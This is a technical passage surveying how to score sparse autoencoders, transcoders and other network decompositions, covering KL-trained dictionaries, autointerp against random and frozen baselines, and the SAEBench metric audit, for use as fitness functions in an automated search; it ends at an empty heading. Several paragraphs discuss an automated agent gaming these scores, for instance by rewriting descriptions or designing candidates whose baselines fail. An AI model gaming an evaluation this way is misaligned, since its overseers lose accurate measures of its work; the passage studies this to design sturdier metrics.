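An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They kept the usual encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, but replaced the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed.

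A standard approximation explains why this should save latents. If the reconstruction is off by a small error $e$, the squared error is $e^\top e$, but the divergence is roughly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output is to each direction in the layer. An SAE trained on squared error spends latents on every direction with a lot of variance. One trained on the output can ignore the directions that $F$ barely registers.

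Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents each at several sparsity levels, then picked three SAEs from the middle of the network with similar increases in loss.

| Training target | Active latents per input (L0) | Latents in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

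Dictionaries trained on the network's output matched the loss of ordinary SAEs with 60% fewer active latents. At equal L0, they increased the loss less than 45% as much. Output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra compute does not fully explain the gap, because ordinary SAEs barely improved with a larger dictionary or twice as much data.

Braun and colleagues asked whether their work ran into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argued that it did not, because an explanation that accounts for more of the network's performance really is better. But their measurements showed a problem with using the output alone.

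### The right output by a different route

Suppose a network represents "princess" in layer 6, converts it to "female" in layer 8, and uses that in layer 11 to predict "her". An SAE at layer 6 could detect "princess" and write the direction for "her" into the residual stream, which would carry it to the output. The output would be right and the KL divergence close to zero. But the SAE would have bypassed the computation in layers 8 and 11, and anyone reading its dictionary would wrongly conclude that the network had already computed the pronoun by layer 6.

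Braun and colleagues found two signs of something like this shortcut, though they could not observe it directly. The SAEs trained only on the output had much larger errors at every later layer than ordinary SAEs, even though the final predictions were equally good. These SAEs also learned quite different features when trained from a different random seed, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output by different routes.

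Bushnaq and colleagues later saw the same instability in transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes these as wide, sparsely active replacements for a network's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. Bushnaq's team matched each latent to the most similar one from a run with another seed. The average similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained on activations and 0.44 for those trained on the network's output. Parameter subcomponents, which also train on the output, scored about 0.5. Agreement between seeds tracked recovery of the true features in the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues, so these are poor results. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give them, since a network might have many equally faithful decompositions.

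The remedy that Braun and colleagues tried was to make the later activations match too. For an SAE at layer $l$ of a network with $n$ layers, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda \|h\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{n-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{n-1} \|\hat{a}_k - a_k\|_2^2$$

where $a_k$ is the original activation at layer $k$ and $\hat{a}_k$ is the activation with the SAE in place. In the princess example, the missing "female" signal after layer 8 would now count as an error. This version kept most of the saving in latents, as the last row of the table shows. Its errors in later layers were almost the same as an ordinary SAE's, and its features were stable across seeds. The cost is that it may again learn some features that hardly affect the output.

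*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains an SAE on reconstruction error as usual and then briefly fine-tunes it on reconstruction error and KL divergence together. This takes less compute than training on the network's output throughout, and the gains were slightly larger. It would suit a search because most of the training can still use saved activations.

A dictionary trained to match the network's activations can still compute them differently from the network, though it has less freedom to do so. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that a transcoder has little freedom to diverge when it must reproduce the network's state after every step, but gives a toy model in which it diverges anyway. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because one latent can write to the current MLP layer and all later ones. In a toy model with a known circuit,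 *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that these transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this. If A causes B and B causes C, a faithful account needs one latent for each step, but a single latent that detects A can write both B and C, so the unfaithful account has a lower L0, as with absorption.

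### Changing the test conditions

A replacement that only imitates the output should break when conditions change. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by replacing all four MLP layers of their small model. They first compared parameter subcomponents with transcoders trained in the usual way, on activations. The subcomponents increased the loss less at a given level of sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. But only the subcomponents had been trained on the output, so the team retrained the transcoders on KL divergence and repeated the comparison.

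The transcoders were tested under three conditions. With clean inputs, each transcoder reads the original model's activations. With propagated errors, it reads activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third condition, only one layer is replaced at a time. A replacement that computed what each MLP layer computes would do about equally well in all three.

| Method | Increase in loss, same conditions as training | Increase in loss, different conditions |
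|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with propagated errors |
| Transcoders trained with propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| Parameter subcomponents | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained with propagated errors had learned to correct for each other's mistakes, so they failed when there were none to correct. This is strong evidence that a good output score can come from compensation between parts. It is weaker evidence for parameter subcomponents, because their training randomly removes pieces from random sets of matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this covers cases resembling both clean inputs and propagated errors, so the "different" conditions were less new to the subcomponents than to the transcoders. The comparison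 also used only one model, with 67 million parameters.

A search can apply a simple version of the test by scoring every candidate under several conditions and keeping the worst result. It could hide at least one condition from the agent so that the agent cannot train on all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues go further and let an adversary choose which supposedly unneeded pieces to remove.

### Beyond one layer and one kind of unit

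An output score only requires a candidate to take in text and return a probability for each next token. SAEs, transcoders, parameter subcomponents and a network with most of its neurons switched off can all do that, whether they replace one layer or all of them. Output scores therefore also work for weight-based methods, which are excluded from tests that require an encoder and a decoder.

It also gives high scores to things that explain nothing. A second language model trained to imitate the first would score well without being a decomposition of it. Adding a sparsity score would not exclude a lookup table like the one in section 1. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could build such a table from weight components without looking inside the network.

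They are also wary of some of their own output scores. They compute one by running the model with only the subcomponents marked as necessary. They track this score during training but leave it out of the training loss, because a decomposition could score almost perfectly without capturing any more of the network's computation. A search that selects candidates by such a score optimises for it, even if no candidate trains on it.

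A fitness function can accept new units without favouring them. An agent that starts from working SAE or transcoder code can make a large gain by training on the network's output instead of its activations, but an SAE changed this way is still a variant by section 1's test. In the clean-input comparison, output-trained transcoders with 16 active latents per layer increased the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for parameter subcomponents. A search that used only that condition would have kept the transcoders and discarded the subcomponents, which are the newer unit, even though the same kind of transcoder did far worse once errors could propagate.

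## Automated interpretability scores tested on random dictionaries

A decomposition can reconstruct activations accurately and preserve the network's output even if nobody understands its parts. Automated interpretability, or autointerp, measures understanding more directly, by scoring how well a language model can predict when a unit fires from a short description of it. The score takes little compute and applies to almost any kind of unit, which makes it attractive for a search, but partly random dictionaries and dictionaries trained on random networks can score nearly as well as ordinary ones.

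### How the score works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where the unit fires.
2. Show some of the texts on which it fires to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
3. Give the description and some new texts to another language model, the scorer, and ask where the unit will fire.
4. Compare the predictions with the unit's actual behaviour.

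This procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The team used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then predict how strongly each would activate on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team also had a stricter test, which put the predicted activations into the network and measured how much its output changed, but they mostly used the correlation because the stricter test took a lot of compute. OpenAI's announcement reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

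Predicting a strength for every token is slow. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treated a description as a yes-or-no classifier instead. They proposed several cheaper tests, and two of them became standard:

- In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and picks out those on which the latent fires.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those are the tokens on which the latent fires.

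With an open model as the scorer, the estimated cost of fuzzing 100,000 latents on 100 texts each was $676, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for the older method. At that price, a search that tested 200 latents per candidate would cost about $1.35 per candidate.

SAEBench scores latents with a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score for one latent as the share of test texts on which the scorer correctly predicts whether the latent fires. If the latent fires on half of the texts, guessing scores 0.5 on average.

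### Agreement with human judges

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions of 81 latents matched the texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for the older token-by-token method and 0.59 for detection.

A low score can mean either that the unit is hard to interpret or that its description is poor. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore scores latents without using descriptions. In its intruder test, the scorer sees five texts with some tokens highlighted and has to find the one on which the latent doesn't fire. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The paper also tries example embedding, which takes even less compute. A small model turns each text into a vector, and a latent scores well if the texts on which it fires lie closer to each other than to other texts.

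Paulo and Belrose did the intruder test by hand for 56 latents from a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time on average. They compared their accuracy on each latent with that latent's automated scores.

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder test done by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

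The comparison favours the automated intruder test because the people did the same task, but it is still good evidence that a language model can stand in for a person on that task.

Dropping the description would also prevent a search from improving its score by writing better descriptions of the same units. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* used agents to revise descriptions repeatedly without changing the units. A revised description beat the original for about 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. A search that uses written descriptions should therefore keep the explainer, the scorer and their prompts fixed.

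### Partly random dictionaries on real models

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn its dictionary to score well. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16), with 73,728 and 131,072 latents. With each ordinary SAE, they trained three frozen baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions that the latents add stay at their random starting values. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, trains as usual.
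- **Frozen Encoder:** the directions that the encoder looks for stay random. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder train.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder trains as usual.

They compared the SAEs on explained variance, autointerp, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a known concept from texts without it, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from that latent. Causal editing copies some latent values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving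 other facts unchanged.

Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of the texts that made it fire most strongly, then classified 100 new texts, half of which made the latent fire. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its Soft-Frozen version 0.88. The table gives the other scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

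| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline did that well on both.

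The fully frozen versions were clearly worse. With JumpReLU SAEs, the Frozen Decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the Frozen Encoder about 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary SAE. Only about 30% of the latents in the BatchTopK Frozen Encoder had autointerp scores above 0.7.

The causal editing scores also understate the gap between the ordinary SAEs and the baselines. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails on the target fact but leaves every other fact alone. One JumpReLU Frozen Decoder on Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 on editing despite an explained variance of 0 and chance-level probing. In the table above, the ordinary SAE is 0.22 above 0.5, and the Frozen Decoder is only 0.05 above it. At the other two layers, even the ordinary SAEs scored just 0.51–0.53, so a baseline could come close to them without changing any facts.

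Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between an ordinary SAE and a frozen version, with three training runs of each. The ordinary SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. They ran autointerp only once, so the autointerp gap of 0.02 has no error bar.

Autointerp also depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder both have fully trained encoders, so the part that autointerp measures is not random. The Frozen Encoder does have a random encoder, and most of its latents scored poorly.

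### How much the closest baseline can learn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder did best overall, and the argument that scores cannot detect learning depends heavily on this baseline. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the probability of a given feature direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than $10^{-315}$. They concluded that the baseline must work by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

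However, a cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. Let $w_0$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a useful direction, each of length one. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. If $w_0$ and $f$ are exactly perpendicular, the latent can move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

This vector has length one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with the starting direction is 0.8, which the constraint permits, and its cosine with the useful direction $f$ is 0.6. If the starting cosine with $f$ is $c$ instead of 0, the latent can reach at most $0.8c + 0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The random latent most aligned with $f$, out of 73,728, would start at about 0.09 and could reach about 0.67.

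The probability calculation shows that no latent can match an arbitrary feature closely. The latents could still be informative, because a cosine of 0.6 is nearly 30 times the typical value for random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on the same SAE. In the table below, the second column follows from the geometry: with a minimum cosine of $\tau$, a latent can reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$ with a perpendicular direction. The last row is the Frozen Decoder with uniformly random directions, as in the Soft-Frozen versions. (The Frozen Decoder in the earlier table started from random directions that followed the statistics of real activations.)

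| Minimum cosine with random start | Possible cosine with a useful direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Moving from the last row to the one above it closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance and 75% of the gap in causal editing. Such a large gain from a little freedom to learn would be surprising if the directions were still effectively random. Sparse probing shows no such pattern, probably because it depends on the encoder, which was free to learn in every row.

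Ordinary SAEs may also stay fairly close to their starting points. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.82 after 10% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while the cosine similarities between the learned directions and their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. If the directions move little after that, the ordinary and Soft-Frozen SAEs are similar, and a good score should rate them similarly.

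The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline figures suggest, which is that autointerp barely distinguishes dictionaries whose directions can align fully with useful features from those whose directions can align only partly. This is still a serious weakness in a fitness function, because a search would barely favor the better-aligned dictionary.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

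In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained ordinary TopK SAEs on several versions of each, including the trained model, the model before training, and copies with weights redrawn at random to match the average and spread of the trained weights. They then used fuzzing to score 100 latents from each SAE.

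In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input every time. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

A random network can still score well because it preserves structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of the same few features with new directions, so an SAE can still find them. A latent that fires on the word "dog" is therefore interpretable even if the network was never trained.

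Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each latent's firing was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not grow, because many latents fired on only one or a few tokens, but the fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

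Other results limit how far this finding extends. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that autointerp distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In a separate study of networks that process chess games, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be a special case, because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

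The paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The current version claims only that a high average score does not prove that the SAE has found learned computation. It explicitly does not claim that SAEs find no more in trained networks than in random ones.

One autointerp score has passed a test of this kind. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures whether strengthening a latent while the model writes produces text that makes the latent's description easier to guess. Trained SAEs scored significantly differently from randomly initialised ones. But the random SAEs had no training, so they were much easier to beat than the frozen baselines.

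### How to raise the score without better understanding

Units that fire on a single word are easy to describe and predict. In a post about their project in the SPAR programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared descriptions written by the standard pipeline, an agent and human experts for 27 latents from Gemma-2-2B. The highest score for each latent averaged 91.6% across the five latents that got at least half of their activation from one token, and 76.7% across the five that got less than a tenth from any one token. These numbers are rough because the groups are so small.

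Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more latents also had higher scores, and Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because the latents become more specific. A search could therefore raise its score by adding latents, or by splitting a general latent into many that each detect one word.

The choice of texts on which the latent does *not* fire matters just as much. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gave the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad for this latent. But if "stop" appears in one random text in a thousand, then on average only 0.05 of 50 random non-firing texts will contain it, and the description will score almost 100%. If half of the 50 texts contained "stop" in other contexts, the same description would score 75%.

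EleutherAI proposed drawing these harder texts from neighbours, which are latents with similar decoder directions. The early version of this method did not fully account for neighbours that fire together.

Testing on random texts also makes feature absorption hard to detect. The "animal" latent from section 2 stays off whenever a dog is present, but the scorer would take "animals" to include dogs and wrongly predict that the latent fires on them. If dogs appear in 1% of the texts on which the latent does not fire, a test with 50 such texts would contain an average of only 0.5 texts with dogs. Absorption would therefore lower the latent's score by only about half a percentage point.

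The choice of firing texts can also make a unit look more interpretable than it is. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that a latent's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, more than 98% of activations, are much noisier. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were less accurate on the rest, and that a test restricted to the strongest examples would miss this.

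The score also undervalues some useful units. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are easier to explain by their effect on the output than by their inputs. A search that relied on detection or fuzzing would tend to discard such latents.

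Careful descriptions can also score badly. For one latent, the description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a fuller human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Across the 27 latents, the human experts' descriptions averaged 58% on detection and the standard pipeline's averaged 85%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer applied detailed descriptions poorly, and report that every method they tried drifted toward gaming the score.

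### Scoring the margin over a frozen baseline

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each score. A search could use this gap as its fitness function:

$$M(c) = S(c) - \max_b S(c_b)$$

Here $S(c)$ is the score of candidate $c$, and $S(c_b)$ is the score of the same design with part $b$ frozen, trained on the same data with the same settings. Subtracting the highest baseline score means the candidate has to beat all of its frozen versions.

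The margin can rank candidates differently from the raw score because each candidate has its own baselines. For instance, adding latents should raise the scores of both the candidate and its frozen versions, so most of that gain would cancel out. Subtracting one fixed baseline from every score would leave the ranking unchanged, as with the ablation loss in section 3.

However, the remaining margins are small. The autointerp margin was about 0.02. If scores for individual latents had a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling 200 latents from each SAE would give the difference in mean scores a standard error of 0.01, before counting any variation between training runs or in the language models that do the scoring. For sparse probing, the BatchTopK margins at the three layers were 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01, while the ordinary SAE's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04.

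Only explained variance had a steady margin (0.07–0.11), with almost no variation between runs. A search that summed the margins on several scores would therefore mostly select for reconstruction, which has the problems described in section 2.

A candidate can also increase its margin by having worse baselines. The ordinary JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B beat its failed Frozen Decoder baseline by 0.30 on probing, but the Soft-Frozen one by only 0.03. Measuring the margin against the strongest baseline handles this case, but an agent could still invent a design that breaks whenever any part of it is frozen. It would be safer to rank candidates by their ordinary scores and require a minimum margin. Either way, each candidate needs four training runs instead of one.

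The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also an awkward baseline for zero because it can learn so much. A candidate that beats it only slightly may still have learned something. The fully frozen versions are easier to interpret, and the Frozen Encoder is the most relevant for autointerp because it is the only one with random firing directions.

### Applying the score to other units

Autointerp needs only a record of when a unit is on. Neurons and transcoder latents provide this directly, and a polytope can be counted as on whenever the activation falls inside its region. A parameter subcomponent's dot product with the input is rarely exactly zero, so it needs an extra rule for when it counts as on. With such a rule, autointerp can score units that do not fit the encoder-and-decoder interface of most SAEBench tests.

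The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is not fair, because the result depends partly on how the experimenter turns a neuron's activity into a firing pattern. Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored far below SAE latents. When they counted only the most active neurons on each token, the neurons' scores rose but stayed below those of the latents.

Bills and colleagues had already used autointerp to search for better units. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, they started with random directions in a layer, had GPT-4 describe each one, and adjusted the direction so that its activity better matched the predictions from that description. Repeating these steps gave an average score of 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The score can therefore guide a search away from neurons. But Bills and colleagues had decided in advance that the new units would be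 directions, and they did not require the directions to reconstruct the layer together. Autointerp rates units one at a time, so a search for decompositions also needs a score for the whole set.

Frozen baselines don't work for neurons, which have no separate encoder or decoder to freeze. A randomised network can provide a baseline for any unit. The search would apply the same method to the trained network and to a copy with random weights, then subtract the second score from the first. This would remove credit for patterns that come from the text alone, but it would also penalise some accurate descriptions. EleutherAI found that a substantial share of SAE latents in the early layers of GPT-2 respond to particular tokens regardless of context. If those layers really represent individual tokens, a correct account of them would score only slightly higher than the random baseline, so this baseline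 is better suited to later layers.

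## The SAEBench suite and the audit of its metrics

Reconstruction error, loss recovered and autointerp each measure one quality of a decomposition, and a search that improves one can damage the others. SAEBench is a candidate for a ready-made fitness function because it measures several qualities of the same SAE and researchers widely use it to compare SAE designs. But an audit in May 2026 found that several of its metrics are too noisy to guide a search, and that two can rank better SAEs below worse ones.

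### What the suite measures

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs cover seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target sparsity levels. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The suite has eight metrics, including loss recovered (reported together with L0) and autointerp. The other six test what the latents represent and the effects of changing them.

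- Sparse probing, described in section 4, asks 35 yes-or-no questions about things such as a text's language or a person's profession. SAEBench gives the classifier the *k* latents whose average activity differs most between the two answers, where *k* is 1, 2 or 5.
- The absorption metric uses spelling. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations) supplies a direction for "starts with S", and the metric measures how much of that direction comes from latents other than the main "starts with S" latents. If the main latents supply a quarter of it on the word "short" and others supply the rest, absorption on that word is 0.75.
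- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. It learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it partly detects gender. The test switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, for instance one for each of five professions. It switches off the latents most relevant to one profession, such as dentist. The score is high if the dentist classifier gets much worse and the others do not.
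- RAVEL is the causal editing test from section 4, which tries to move Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak. A trained mask chooses which latents to copy.
- The unlearning metric finds latents that fire on text about dangerous biology but rarely on ordinary text, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. It measures how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls, counting only settings that keep at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions.

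The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that switching off the latents achieves:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the change, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95, the score would be 0.33.

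For TPP, let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the test switches off the latents for class $i$. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) writes the score so that higher is better:

$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If each classifier lost 10 percentage points when its own latents were off, and 1 point when another class's were, TPP would be 0.09.

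For both SCR and TPP, the code adds the SAE's reconstruction error back before applying the classifier. This ensures that only the chosen latents change the result, but it also means that neither score penalises poor reconstruction. A search that used them would need a separate reconstruction score.

### Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less and separate more

Between L0s of 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues reported a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical designs on some metrics, particularly SCR and absorption. This advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

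The gap grew with dictionary size. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and autointerp for every design but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The SCR scores of Matryoshka SAEs generally rose with size, while those of most other designs fell.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger ordinary dictionaries split general concepts into many narrow latents. They also considered whether SCR falls simply because switching off 20 latents affects a smaller share of a larger dictionary. But for most designs, SCR still fell with dictionary size when they switched off more latents.

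The nested loss plausibly explains the Matryoshka advantage. If the first few latents must reconstruct a dog without a later "dog" latent, the "animal" latent has to stay on. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on synthetic data, where an ordinary SAE's parent latents switched off when a child was present and the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also noted that Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but the best features on SynthSAEBench, which matched the result on language models.

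The SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions weakly. A search that used a small model to save money might choose a different design from one that used Gemma-2-2B. Two of the five wins were on SCR and TPP, the metrics that the audit later rejected, but this does not affect the wins on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

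In the first release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the earlier scores looked good because many latents never fired. A search that rewarded only low absorption could therefore favor SAEs with many latents that never fire.

### Turning eight numbers into a decision

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the metrics into one number because users care about different things, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The best sparsity level also depends on the metric. Low L0 often helps human interpretability, while reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP improve with higher L0.

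A search loop still needs a rule for keeping or dropping each candidate. If the rule is a weighted sum, the weights determine what the search finds, and noise can matter as much as the weights. One version of TPP varies by about 0.021 between runs on the same SAE, while the steadiest probing metric varies by about 0.002. If a search added the two without weighting them, noise in TPP would often determine which of two similar candidates was kept.

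The alternative is to keep every candidate on the Pareto frontier. This needs no weights, but it discards far fewer candidates as the number of metrics grows. If 100 candidates are equally good and their scores are independent random noise, about 5 will be on the frontier with two metrics, 14 with three and 82 with eight.

Treating the metrics as independent is a reasonable approximation for similar SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared how different metrics ranked the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was +0.44 for four very different SAEs, but only +0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. Even within a single metric, sparse probing, the rankings of the variants at *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

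A single search score can hide trade-offs between metrics. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an automated research system from Sakana AI. One of the system's tasks starts from SAEBench and rewards progress on reconstruction and sparsity. A richer encoder reduced the reconstruction error but worsened a feature-perturbation metric. If that metric resembled TPP, the audit's findings make the size of the harm uncertain.

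A practical compromise is to raise one reliable score and set minimum values for the others. A candidate would then have to improve the main score without lowering any other score by more than its noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly recommends keeping the individual measurements and their uncertainty instead of trusting the overall ranking.

### Repeated runs on the same SAE

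In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six metrics: sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, autointerp and sae-probes (a newer form of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five). He left out absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

The first test ran each metric five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between scores was noise. In the table, "top-50" means the test switches off 50 latents. The last column gives the difference in scores needed to conclude with 95% confidence that one SAE is better than another, if each has been scored once.

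| Metric | Noise as share of mean | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, average score | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top-10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top-500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
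| TPP, top-50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, top-10 | 39% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

RAVEL's average score varied by only 0.001, although its two parts, success at changing the target fact and success at preserving other facts, each varied by nearly 0.02. A gain in one part must have come with a nearly equal loss in the other, probably because training the mask produces a different balance between them each time. A search should use the average and ignore differences in either part.

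### Picking the best of many noisy scores

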